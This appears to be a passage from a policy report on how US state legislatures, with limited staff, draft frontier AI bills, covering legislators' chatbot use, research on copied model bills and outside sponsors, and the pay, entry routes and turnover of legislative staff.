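Members and staff increasingly ask an AI model for that help. In NCSL's survey, 20% of the legislative staff who responded used AI in their work in 2024, and 44% did in 2025. Both figures rest on few responses. The 2024 survey had only 79, from 40 states, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). In both years 16 respondents said their office had a policy on AI. McNally, in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter for legislative staff, gives the share with a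 policy as 20% in 2024 and 23.5% in 2025, which implies about 68 responses in the second year. The rise from 20% to 44% would then be from about 16 people to about 30, in a workforce of more than 33,000.

Staff use of AI has very probably grown, since a change that large would be unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample. But people chose whether to answer, so we can't use the survey to work out how many staff use AI. Will Clark, who runs the survey, thinks the true figure is higher because some people won't admit to using AI. It could also be lower if staff who like AI were more likely to answer. *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Canada, 2025), a set of NCSL slides for Vermont legislators, describes policies that range from a ban on AI tools to advice to use judgement.

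Legislators use AI too. Most of the 40 Ohio members who answered a March 2026 poll used it in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Hoheisel explained why in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026): "You have a lot of workload and no staff to help you out." Research that used to take him hours now takes minutes. He also pastes in bill language and asks which other states have enacted it, a search that an aide or a legislative librarian would otherwise do.

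"No staff" probably means he has no staff of his own to do the work. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, another Kansas representative and a Democrat, told Irwin that legislative staff exist to write the summaries and find the figures that members now request from chatbots. She blamed the pace of the session, in which the House voted on 113 bills in two days in February. A central research office can't brief every member on all of those bills in that time, but a chatbot can at least produce something on each one.

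Priestley also uses AI to check lobbyists' statements during hearings, and told The Economist that she had "actually caught lobbyists in lies". In larger legislatures, staff with time to prepare have always done this for members. For a member with no staff to help her, AI may provide the first independent check on a company's testimony that she has had during a hearing.

Hoheisel finds that chatbots invent the most when he asks about case law, where a legislator who isn't a lawyer is least likely to notice. In South Dakota, Representative Kent Roe runs draft bills through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for what he calls a "constitutional stress test". He sometimes repeats a prompt ten or even a hundred times to settle on the right answer. Repetition exposes answers that vary at random, but a model may get a point of law wrong in the same way every time.

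Small errors matter more in a bill than in a speech. Altaf Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, told Irwin that adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a bill means, and that AI should not be used for drafting for the foreseeable future. People also make such errors, as the two stray words in SB 1047 show. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and may be good at finding people's, but a member still needs to know what the text was meant to say.

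In practice, the central drafting office does the checking. John McCullough, the head of South Dakota's research council, says lawyers, editors and researchers still review bills that members draft with AI. His state has roughly 60 legislative staff, the fewest in the country. Lawyers who draft for Congress say they spend longer fixing a bill written by AI than they would have spent writing it (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*), so some of the time a member saves is added to the lawyers' work. Congress has far more staff than any statehouse, so the problem could be worse in a small one.

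In April 2026 Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued two documents to set rules for its staff's use of AI. A small team of IT analysts wrote them, and the office also ran training sessions. One document explains that a language model predicts text and doesn't look up facts, so staff may use it to draft, summarise and format but shouldn't trust it as an authority. Staff may not use AI for a task if they can't remove confidential information from the request. This rule is important in a legislature because a member's request for a bill may be secret until the bill is introduced.

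The other document works through a real assignment, a summary of state funding for a treatment centre. Staff tell the model what role to take and who will read the result, then narrow the answer with further prompts. At the fifth step they close ChatGPT and check every figure and statement by hand. McNally recommends the approach to other states, though her employer, the POPVOX Foundation, promotes the use of AI in legislatures and so benefits if that use looks manageable. Checking by hand limits the time saved. It also requires staff, which Idaho's central office has but a member working alone often does not.

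Using chatbots to work on frontier AI bills creates a conflict of interest that other subjects don't have. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI make the chatbots that legislators use, and bills like HB 286 are aimed at companies of that kind. A member who asks ChatGPT whether a duty on OpenAI is workable is consulting a product of a company that lobbies on such duties. The Kansas representative Rui Xu warned colleagues in general terms to watch for bias in chatbots. These accounts contain no evidence that an answer favoured the chatbot's maker. A member could reduce the risk by putting the same question to rival companies' models, though the rivals may share an interest on some points, such as liability.

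Washington State's legislature is redrafting its AI policy, partly to settle whether the prompts staff type into a chatbot are public records. If they are, public records could show more clearly who asked for what in a bill written with ChatGPT than in one that began as a draft emailed by a lobbyist.

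## What research shows about bills written by outsiders

Political scientists studied outside drafters long before the first frontier AI bill. They have found that interest groups supply a great deal of statutory text, but they disagree about why legislators accept it. One explanation is that groups mainly help members who already want the same law. Another is that members have too little staff to write much themselves, so whoever supplies a draft decides what the law contains. The dispute over who wrote SB 1047 was partly about which of these had happened.

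### Lobbying as free staff work

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, tried to explain why lobbyists in Congress spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That would be a waste if lobbying worked by buying votes or changing minds. Contributions also looked too small to buy much. An earlier study had estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in contributions. Think tanks that gave no campaign money still got plenty of access.

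Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying as a legislative subsidy, meaning free labour and information that lobbyists give to friendly offices. Suppose an office has 100 hours for legislation and spends 20 of them on AI. If a group does ten hours of work that the office would have done anyway, such as writing a speech, the office now has the equivalent of 110 hours. If its priorities haven't changed, it spends 22 on AI and 88 on everything else, so the group's ten hours of work add only two hours to the time spent on AI.

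A lobbying group does better if the legislative office also has to contribute. When a lobbyist brings an idea for an amendment, an aide must put other work aside to develop it and find votes. Hall and Deardorff compare the group's help in such cases to a matching grant. If the group adds an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, 20 hours of office time produce 40 hours of work, so the office can make progress on AI with less of its own time.

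If this theory is right, groups will help their strongest allies most, seldom approach undecided members and leave opponents alone. They will also prefer allies with productive offices, such as committee leaders with professional staff. That last prediction fits poorly with the common view that lobbyists take advantage of legislators who have no help.

### Members with little of their own to add

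Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, applied the idea of a subsidy to state legislators with very few resources. He argued that if a group makes one kind of bill much easier to produce, members who lack the resources to write their own will pass more of that kind.

His test case was the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong, and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000. Members could get finished bill text, ask ALEC's researchers for help and have its experts testify. An Oregon member, Gene Whisnant, called it a great resource. His staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week while the legislature was out of session.

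The two accounts overlap, since both expect groups to do best with sympathetic members. They differ most over staff.

| | Subsidy to allies | Lack of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses outside text most | Members who share the group's aim, especially those with productive offices | Members with little time, staff or experience, especially if they lean the group's way |
| How much they change it | Substantially, if the office has staff to work on it | Little |
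| Which groups gain | Any group with expertise and an ally | Groups with finished drafts to hand out, which in the ALEC data means business |
| Effect of hiring more staff | Allies get more out of the same lobbyist | Members rely less on outside text |

The second row is partly an inference, because Hall and Deardorff say that an office has to put in work of its own but don't discuss how much members rewrite a group's text. Hertel-Fernandez attributes a third view to the political scientist Lynda Powell, who argues that interest groups have more influence in full-time legislatures because a seat there is worth more and campaigns cost more.

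### The ALEC scorecard

Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked internal ALEC document listing the 231 laws that states had based on its model bills in 1995. He compared the totals for 49 states with a survey of legislators from the same year. He estimated that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy would pass 14 ALEC bills, compared with about two for a state whose legislators spent the most. The median state passed three. States with less professional legislatures and more conservative governments also passed more.

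He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Just over half had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Members who held no committee leadership post took an estimated 17% of their bills from ALEC, against 7% for those with three or more posts. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subject better, so this fits the view that legislators rely on model bills when they lack staff and expertise. It also counts against the idea that groups give their text mainly to the most productive offices, although those offices may use lobbyists' help that doesn't involve model bills.

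Hertel-Fernandez concludes that a lack of capacity matters most among conservatives. The gap between the least and most professional legislature would be eleven ALEC bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. But conservative states pass more ALEC bills to begin with, and the regression's interaction term, which tests for an additional effect, is close to zero (0.008, with a standard error of 0.049). Staffing may therefore matter about as much in a liberal state, in proportion to the number of ALEC bills it passes.

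Members of well-staffed legislatures evidently used ready-made text too. Illinois, whose legislature is nearly full-time, had the most ALEC bills introduced (52) and was among the top four states for bills passed (11). California had 41 introduced and New York had 37, but both were near the bottom for bills passed. Staff may have helped to stop bills after they were introduced, but in California and New York a liberal majority would have helped to stop them too.

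These are correlations from one year, and Hertel-Fernandez says he can't show that the same legislators would have turned ALEC down if they'd had more help. Better evidence for that comes from Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate, who saw fellow progressives introduce ALEC bills without realising what was in them. "We don't know what we don't know," he said. Those members weren't ALEC's allies, so a pure subsidy theory doesn't easily explain why they introduced its bills.

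Hertel-Fernandez found no group on the left that had legislators as members and as much money as ALEC. His data therefore can't show whether short-staffed legislatures favour business or favour whoever has a draft bill.

### How researchers detect copied text

Later studies used software to compare bills. The simplest method counts how often each word appears in two texts and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. The software multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The score runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions.

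A bill might contain only the words "developer", four times, and "report", three times. If a second bill uses each word as often as the first and adds "audit" five times, their similarity score is (4×4 + 3×3 + 0×5) divided by (√25 × √50), or about 0.71. The Texas and Indiana laws that let parents safely hand over a newborn have roughly the same score. Indiana copied passages from Texas but lowered the age limit for the baby and added protection for the identity of the person leaving it.

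The method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the developer shall notify the agency" from "the agency shall notify the developer". Other methods look for shared phrases. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts runs of five, eight and ten identical words, then uses a language model to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. It shows an example of copying among West Virginia's AI guidance, Utah's AI guidance and a template from the group TeachAI. These documents are for schools, but the same tools would work on bills.

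None of these scores shows who copied from whom, and two states that seem to have copied each other may have used the same group's draft. On two issues that Garrett and Jansa studied, legislators relied on interest groups' model texts rather than on other states' laws, according to their post for LSE (2015). This also matters when comparing frontier AI bills, because Secure AI Project worked on the texts in California, Illinois and Utah.

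Legislators can also hide where a bill's ideas came from. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, said that as a legislator he would bring ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own.

The totals depend heavily on the method:

- In 2019, USA Today and the Arizona Republic compared nearly a million bills from the previous eight years with known model legislation. They found at least 10,000 that were almost entirely copied, of which more than 2,100 became law.
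- The Center for Public Integrity, in a separate analysis, put the number of copycat bills in the tens of thousands.
- Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, had nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group. They trained software to recognise bills that shared either the wording or the underlying concepts, and estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws from them between 1995 and 2013.

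The last figure averages 83 laws a year, while ALEC's scorecard lists 231 for 1995 alone. That may have been an unusually good year for ALEC. ALEC may also have overstated its count, though Hertel-Fernandez checked ten states and matched nearly all the listed proposals to real laws. Or the software may have missed bills that legislators had reworked.

The newspapers' 10,000 bills are only about 1% of those they searched. That share is a minimum for one kind of outside drafting, because a computer can match a bill only against published or leaked text. It can't find a draft that a group wrote for a single senator and sent to the drafting office in confidence.

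### Do better-staffed legislatures copy less?

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They compared each new law with every earlier state's law on the same subject and kept the highest similarity score on a 0–100 scale. Their analysis also accounted for the lack of text from states that did not adopt a policy.

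The researchers measured professionalism mainly with the Squire index, which combines legislators' pay, session length and staff resources. On the version they used, New Hampshire scored lowest at 0.27 and California highest at 6.26. They estimated that a law in California would score about 21 points lower for similarity than one in New Hampshire. With another index that varies over time, the estimated difference was 14 points.

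The researchers also tested which part of professionalism mattered. In a model that included pay, session length and staff spending, only staff spending was clearly associated with less copying. An extra $100,000 per legislator was associated with a score about four points lower. But the data didn't fit the model's statistical assumptions, and the association with staff spending was no longer significant in a version that relaxed them. The paper supports a link between professionalism and original text, but it is much weaker evidence that hiring staff would lead to more original text.

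Copying bills can do harm. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa also studied organ donor registrations and found that policies were about 12% less successful where states had copied them, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). He added that having the policy at all gave a state most of the benefit.

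Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, extended the work to 18 policies. They found that legislatures with more resources rewrote borrowed text more on average, but when a policy was complex, poorly resourced legislatures rewrote it about as much as the others did.

Utah's HB 286 fits that exception because it makes several changes to California's text. But text similarity scores can show only that somebody adapted a bill, not who did. Secure AI Project may have done most of the adapting in Utah, in which case a low similarity score would reflect an outside group's capacity and be weak evidence of the legislature's.

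### Outside sponsors in California

California's official bill analyses often name the outside sponsor, so researchers there can count outside involvement without matching bill text to outside drafts. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) used analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor listed on 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. A bill with an outside sponsor was therefore at least 2.25 times as likely to become law as one without.

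Newspaper counts give similar results. The San Jose Mercury News, as quoted by the journalism magazine CJR, found that outside interests sponsored more than 1,800 bills in 2007–08, about 39% of the total, and that these bills accounted for 60% of the laws passed. About half of the sponsored bills became law, compared with about 20% of the rest, according to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*.

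KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* found that 67% of sponsored bills passed in 2013–14, compared with 43% of all bills. It described the 67% as an improvement on 60% in 2007–08, but seems to have confused two figures. Sponsored bills made up 60% of the laws from that earlier session, and only about half of the sponsored bills introduced passed.

California doesn't require legislators to name a sponsor, but there is a strong norm of doing so. One analysis from 2001–02 even lists the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. However, a legislator's chief of staff told KQED that people in the Capitol had learned from the Mercury News stories to stop identifying so many sponsors, so later counts of sponsored bills may be too low. If offices mostly left out controversial sponsors, the success rate of sponsored bills would also look too high.

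A sponsor brings research, witnesses and a campaign, all of which could help a bill pass. Groups also choose their bills and authors carefully, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, so some sponsored bills would have done well anyway. Kroeger compared sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones and still found that sponsorship was related to passage. The comparison reduces this problem, but it can't account for things nobody recorded, such as whether a group already knew that the committee chair liked the idea.

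These figures are a serious problem for a simple version of the capacity account. California ranks first on the Squire index, yet outside groups were involved in most of its laws. Its legislative staff seem to work on outsiders' bills at least as much as they reduce the need for them. Within the Legislature, though, Kroeger found that members used fewer bills from outside groups as they gained experience, much as committee leaders used fewer ALEC bills in 1995. Senator Scott Wiener had carried major bills since at least 2018 and still relied on sponsors for both of his frontier AI bills, which suggests he needed help with the subject more than with legislating.

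### AI laws outside the large states

*AI Watermarking* (2026) examined legislation on labelling AI-generated content, including 32 documents from 18 states. Six became law. California enacted two of its five, and Colorado, Florida, Utah and Wisconsin each enacted their only one. New York enacted none of its seven.

The numbers are too small to show much about staffing, and the bills ranged from labels on election advertisements to penalties for removing a disclosure. Most of the failed bills died because the session ended. But a part-time legislature can pass an AI law, as the 2026 chatbot laws in states such as Idaho also show. Counting bills introduced would have made New York look like the leader.

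So well-staffed states took an early lead on frontier AI bills, but not on AI laws in general. Staff probably helped Wiener's bills survive months of amendments. But California is also home to most of the companies concerned, and New York and Illinois then passed versions of California's text. Hansen and colleagues note that earlier research on whether professional legislatures innovate more is surprisingly mixed.

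### Applying the theories to frontier AI bills

The subsidy account describes much of what happened in California. Wiener already had an outline when he looked for sponsors, and his capable office and record of passing difficult laws made him the kind of ally Hall and Deardorff expect groups to choose. But the theory takes his interest in AI risk as given, and some of the AI workers and founders he talked to may have been persuading him well before anyone subsidised his work. Hall and Deardorff allow for persuasion but think it is relatively uncommon.

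Their theory explains the next stage less well. It predicts that lobbyists won't lobby their opponents, yet the Chamber of Commerce and Anthropic both got changes they had asked for in bills they weren't supporting. This looks like ordinary bargaining, since Wiener needed votes and a governor's signature, and companies could make both harder to get.

The capacity account fits Utah better, because advocates did much of the staff work on HB 286. But those advocates wanted to regulate the AI companies. Hertel-Fernandez concluded that thin staffing helps business, but this depended on business having the only large supply of finished drafts. Safety groups now have their own drafts and policy specialists, and Fiefia was already sympathetic to their aims. Because members can get drafts from several sources, their prior views probably matter more than they did in 1995.

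New York and Illinois are the clearest exceptions to the pattern of legislatures copying bills because they lack staff. Both have far more staff than Utah, yet both followed California's text closely. Governor Hochul insisted on the text in New York, and Illinois legislators wanted the states' laws to match. Inability to write a law was not the main reason in either state. Hansen and colleagues' method would detect heavy copying in both, but it couldn't show whether a governor's ultimatum or a shortage of staff had caused it.

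If capacity means technical knowledge, a lack of it plausibly explains only part of the borrowing. The Squire index measures money and time but not technical knowledge, which California's legislature may lack almost as much as Utah's does. That would explain why Wiener wanted technical sponsors despite having staff. But Bores had much of that knowledge himself and still relied on other people's text.

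Most of the research is also too coarse for these bills, because it records whether a bill passed or how much of its wording resembles another text. Companies won many of their most valuable changes to SB 53 by having something removed or narrowed. Cutting the highest fine changes one number in a long bill, and narrowing the theft clause takes only a few words, so these edits would barely change a similarity score for the whole bill.

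## The jobs behind the bills: tasks, pay, entry and turnover

A company that wants to remove a few words from a frontier AI bill has to persuade whoever remembers why they were added. That person could hold any of five jobs, each with a different employer. The pay figures in the table are for California and come from job notices posted in 2026.

| Job | Work on an AI bill | Employer | Owes a duty to | Monthly pay |
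|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative director | Develops the proposal, meets supporters and opponents, prepares the member for hearings | A legislator's office | The member | $7,334–$10,359 |
| Committee analyst | Writes the analysis, negotiates amendments | A committee | The chair and the committee | $3,932–$18,233, over three grades |
| Drafting lawyer | Turns instructions into statutory text | The central drafting office | The legislature, and in confidence the member who made the request | Civil service scale |
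| Policy counsel at an outside sponsor | Supplies technical wording, testifies, tracks amendments | An advocacy group | The group's cause | Set by the group |
| Academic adviser | Reviews evidence, recommends principles | A university or think tank | The institution and the standards of the field | Usually a university salary |

### What the work involves

A legislative director manages all of a member's bills. In the California State Assembly's *Job Listings* (2026), Assemblymember Leticia Castillo advertised for a legislative director to research proposals, brief her for hearings and guide other staff. She wanted four years' legislative experience, or one very good year as a senior legislative assistant, but no subject expertise. Because the job covers everything from water to schools, the first person in the Capitol to read an AI proposal may understand deadlines and votes well but know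 very little about AI models.

The salary range for Castillo's post is about $88,000 to $124,000 a year. A legislative director for Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, earned $8,320 a month in February 2026, or just under $100,000 a year, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Staff Salaries* (2026).

Committee analysts need more knowledge of the subject, though committees differ on how much. The state Senate now has a committee on privacy and digital technologies, whose advertisement for an analyst, copied in Jobright's *Consultant*, requires knowledge of AI policy and lists negotiating bill language among the duties. When the Assembly Judiciary Committee recruited in January 2026, it wanted an attorney who could write and negotiate, and it preferred but didn't require a background in technology law or a few other fields, according to the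 California State Assembly's *Job Listings* (2026).

An analyst's duty to the chair can conflict with the job of checking bills. In 2023 the Assembly privacy committee sought someone who could advise members on complex legislation and also staff bills for the chair, according to the California State Assembly's *Job Listings* (2023). At a hearing in March 2026, the chair, Bauer-Kahan, presented her own bill to the committee and thanked the staff for their work on it, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Staff who have helped a chair with a bill are not independent judges of it. This problem did not arise in the Assembly with SB 1047 and SB 53 because their author was a senator.

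The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had few people to do the checking. Its *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists two consultants and a secretary. Split evenly, the 42 bills that went to the committee first that year would have come to 21 per consultant, plus bills that arrived from the Senate. John Bennett, who signed the committee's analyses of SB 53, isn't on the list, so the load was probably lighter for part of the year.

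Bennett's July analysis for the California State Assembly also shows where a generalist gets technical knowledge. He cited an international panel's report on AI safety, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their own model tests, and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation's advocacy arm had sponsored SB 1047. These sources are reasonable, but an analyst with a few weeks and no way to test a model can only compare what interested parties have written about it.

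Drafting lawyers need to know existing law and write precisely, and they have the strictest duty of confidentiality of the five jobs. California's Office of Legislative Counsel describes itself as a small, nonpartisan civil service department that provides legal services. In 2025 it advertised for a branch manager with authority to settle a wide range of legal questions and commit the office to a course of action. Civil servants don't lose their jobs when a member loses an election, so the drafting office may have the most institutional knowledge in the legislature, though confidentiality limits how much its lawyers can share.

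A sponsor's policy counsel has no such limits. Nathan Calvin, for example, could take what he had learned from SB 1047 to a new employer and use it on SB 53. The public part of the job is short. At Bauer-Kahan's hearing, each side could call two main witnesses for three minutes each. On a bill about AI in the workplace, representatives of two of the sponsoring labour groups filled both places in support, according to CalMatters' transcript. Sponsors do most of their work before the hearing, when they supply wording and answer questions from aides, who know which cause the counsel represents.

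Academic advisers need to be able to weigh evidence, and they have the most freedom to say that a bill is wrong. They also have the least to do with its text. After the California working group published its report, committee staff and lobbyists argued over what it meant.

### Good pay at the top, modest pay at the bottom

California pays experienced committee staff well. A principal consultant, the highest of the three grades in the Judiciary Committee's notice, can earn almost $219,000 a year, while an associate consultant can start at about $47,000. The committee expected to pay its chief counsel $14,000 to $18,000 a month, according to a separate State Assembly notice. Most of the salary limits for the three grades were 6% higher in January 2026 than in the privacy committee's notice three years earlier, probably less than inflation.

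Staff in the New York State Assembly earn much less. In 2024 the news site New York Focus found that low pay and punishing hours were driving people out of the chamber's central Program and Counsel office. Some staff had slept in their offices. The departures slowed the Assembly's work, and staff told the site that colleagues had dropped bills nobody opposed.

The Assembly raised the office's pay soon afterwards by an average of more than 10%, according to *Assembly Staff Receive Raises After New York Focus Reporting on Low Pay* (Mellins, 2025). No other major Assembly office got a larger average raise. One lawyer's salary rose from about $65,000 to $77,000 a year, and one policy analyst's from about $53,000 to $62,000. Even then, the lawyer earned little more than the roughly $75,000 minimum for a senior consultant in California. Inflation had been cutting the office's real wages for several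 years before the raise.

The New York Senate still pays more than the Assembly, and many Assembly staff have moved there. The loss is limited because lawyers who move still work on New York's laws, but it weakens the Assembly in negotiations with the Senate and the governor. A former Assembly lawyer told Mellins that staff who stay "for four or five years" get better at dealing with lobbyists, advocates and the governor.

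Two former employees told Mellins that higher pay would or might have kept them. That is some evidence that the raises will help, but Mellins doesn't say how many employees have left since. The payroll records came out in September 2025, three months after the Assembly passed the RAISE Act, so they are not evidence of how well the office handled that bill.

Short careers are common in California too, despite better pay. In February 2017, 54% of Assembly staff had worked there for three years or less and 29% for less than a year, according to *assembly staff statistics* (2017), a count posted on onevoter.org. The median was two years and five months. These figures are nearly ten years old, and they exaggerate inexperience because staff who came from the Senate or returned after a break count as new. They also include district office staff, who rarely work on bills.

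### Ways in

People usually start at the Capitol in a general fellowship or a junior post. The California State Assembly runs a fellowship for people who are at least 20 and have a bachelor's degree. It begins in October with an orientation, then places each fellow in a member's office under senior staff. Fellows also attend a weekly seminar at Sacramento State University and earn six units of graduate credit. The programme teaches the legislative process, which Castillo wanted a director to know.

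Scientists have a separate route into legislative offices. In 2009 the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit founded at the Legislature's request, began placing people with doctorates there for a year. It had trained 172 fellows by 2025, according to Alberts and colleagues (2025), who helped to create or run the programme. In its flyer for the 2026 class, CCST offered up to 15 places with salary and benefits. It named AI and cybersecurity among the subjects. CCST's latest call for applications required a doctorate in science, social science or engineering by 15 September 2026 and the right to work in the United States.

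CCST first chose fellows much as a university would. Interviews resembled short oral exams on the candidate's research, and some of the excellent scientists who passed them had trouble settling into legislative work. They had to give quick answers outside their field, take direction and listen to politics they disliked. CCST now judges candidates on five qualities, in this order:

1. leadership potential
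2. communication and collaboration
3. commitment to the programme's mission
4. ability to benefit from the fellowship
5. scientific and technical ability

The doctorate already guarantees much of the fifth quality, so the order is less odd than it sounds for a science fellowship. A bigger limitation for AI bills is that fellows may have trained in any science. A marine biologist can learn to read a paper on model testing, and will probably do it better than most aides, but won't start with the knowledge Alex Bores had.

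At least one science fellow, Slater Sharp, went on to work on these bills. He co-wrote the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047, which found several loopholes. According to CalMatters' transcript, when he rejoined the committee as a senior consultant in March 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced him as "our former science fellow" and said he had been working in her personal office. She didn't name the programme or say when he was a fellow, but the title matches CCST's. The fellowship worked as intended, since his temporary placement led to a permanent job in the same committee.

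Technology fellowships mostly place people in Washington, DC. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* shows its 2025 fellows working for members and committees of Congress, including one who works on AI for Senator Amy Klobuchar. No comparable AI policy fellowship appears to place people regularly in state legislatures, even though the states have passed the frontier AI laws. Alumni of the California Council on Science and Technology's fellowship have helped start general science fellowships in Washington State, Idaho and Massachusetts.

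### Whose interests come with a fellow?

A donor who pays a fellow's salary might want to influence the office where the fellow works. CCST addresses this mainly by having a committee of science policy experts from around the country, rather than donors, choose the fellows. Alberts and colleagues say CCST designed the selection process to be free of political and special-interest influence. The programme also trains fellows in confidentiality. This became more important in 2019, when it began placing several fellows at a time in the executive branch and legislators asked how it would keep each branch's confidential information from the other.

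The funding has also become more independent. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation helped start the programme with a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million. The state then contributed $11.5 million in 2019 and $10 million each in 2022 and 2023, and the programme reached its goal of a $30 million endowment, enough for up to ten fellows a year. Donors can't threaten to withdraw money from an endowment, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum left when its support for state legislators drew criticism.

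But philanthropists still pay for most of the other five to seven places in a full class. Bruce Alberts sat on the boards of both CCST and the Moore Foundation, the early programme's main funder, when he supported the idea at the foundation. For several years, fellows attended an annual lunch there and told donors about their work. Alberts and colleagues call those stories the "secret sauce" of fundraising. Nothing in their account suggests that a donor told a fellow what to advise, but fellows who know that next year's places depend on good stories have a reason to tell ones that donors will like.

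Even if a neutral panel chose every fellow, a donor could still influence what a legislature worked on by choosing which subjects to fund. A foundation could pay only for AI safety fellows, for example, or an AI company could pay for fellows in innovation policy. A general science programme spreads that influence across many subjects, and public money reduces it further. If a donor set up an AI fellowship for statehouses, sensible minimum rules would be to publish the donor's name and keep fellows off bills that the donor lobbies on.

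### Where the knowledge goes

Staff who leave a legislature take their knowledge to their next employer, which may lobby their former colleagues. An article from CalChamber (2024) opposing an AI bill describes the career of Daylami, a Chamber of Commerce policy advocate. She had spent nearly ten years in the Capitol, most recently as chief consultant of the Assembly privacy committee, where she advised its chair during the negotiations over California's main consumer privacy law. She then worked at a law firm before joining the Chamber. The move was not improper and probably improved the Chamber's letters, but the committee had to replace her and then face an opponent who knew its work firsthand.

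The two legislators who knew frontier AI bills best both ran for Congress in 2026. One of them, Scott Wiener, won his San Francisco race in November and will succeed Nancy Pelosi, who had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Pelosi leaves the seat in January (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026).

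Bores lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026; Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026). New York elects its Assembly every two years, and a member who runs for Congress normally gives up the state seat, so Bores will probably leave Albany despite losing.

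Donors from the AI industry funded groups on both sides of his race. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million for him, and Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported these figures six days before the vote.

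Since more of this money supported Bores than opposed him, his defeat is weak evidence that the industry beat him. The race was also crowded, and he had a strong opponent. His warning that the spending would deter other state legislators is more plausible. Tech Brew reported that Leading the Future had $100 million and announced Bores as its first target. A legislator considering an AI bill can expect opponents like that, but can't count on a rival company to pay for a defence. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to lead.

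Bores told Tech Brew that a member with unusual expertise can get bills written that wouldn't otherwise exist, and he offered this as a reason to send him to Washington. Albany would lose that expertise if he went. Wiener will take his knowledge to Congress, which may need it more, but the timing is awkward for California because any update to SB 53's definitions will take another bill, and the senator who negotiated the current ones will be gone. His aides' jobs depend on his seat, so they will have to follow him or find another office to work for.

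Some of what they knew is recorded in the public committee analyses, and Sharp is back on the committee that wrote one of them. The reasons for late deals, such as the narrowing of the theft clause in September 2025, mostly aren't recorded publicly. By January, the people who remember those reasons best may be lobbyists and the sponsors' policy staff.

### What keeping it would cost

Higher pay is the easiest remedy to start with. An extra $10,000 a year for each of 100 central staff in the New York Assembly would cost $1 million before benefits, about 0.7% of the $144 million provided for the Assembly in the New York State Senate's budget bill, *Legislature and Judiciary 2025-26*. The same bill provides $21.3 million for the salaries of 150 members, or $142,000 each, so staff raises may be politically difficult despite their small share of the budget. The evidence for raises comes mostly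 from people who had already quit. Raises would also go equally to staff who never see a technology bill, and they can't by themselves make anyone an expert on AI.

Permanent technical posts deal with that more directly. One principal consultant at the top of California's scale costs almost $219,000 a year before benefits, and a committee could hire someone good for less. Supporters can point to a survey of 67 former CCST fellows, reported by Alberts and colleagues, in which 89% said their offices had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding, and 56% said this happened every week or month. Fellows were judging their own usefulness, and the survey covered every field of science, so the figures may overstate how useful they were. But Sam Blakeslee, a former senator, also said that fellows could recognise when lobbyists were misusing poor science, and anyone can check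 the loopholes that Sharp and his colleague found in SB 1047.

If CCST spends 4% of its endowment a year on fellowships, it has $1.2 million, or $120,000 for each of ten fellows. The same money would pay five principal consultants at the top rate. The fellows have recent training and cost the host office nothing, but they start out knowing little about the Capitol and leave after a year. About 36% of former fellows were working in California state government in 2024, so the programme does add to the permanent workforce, though slowly.

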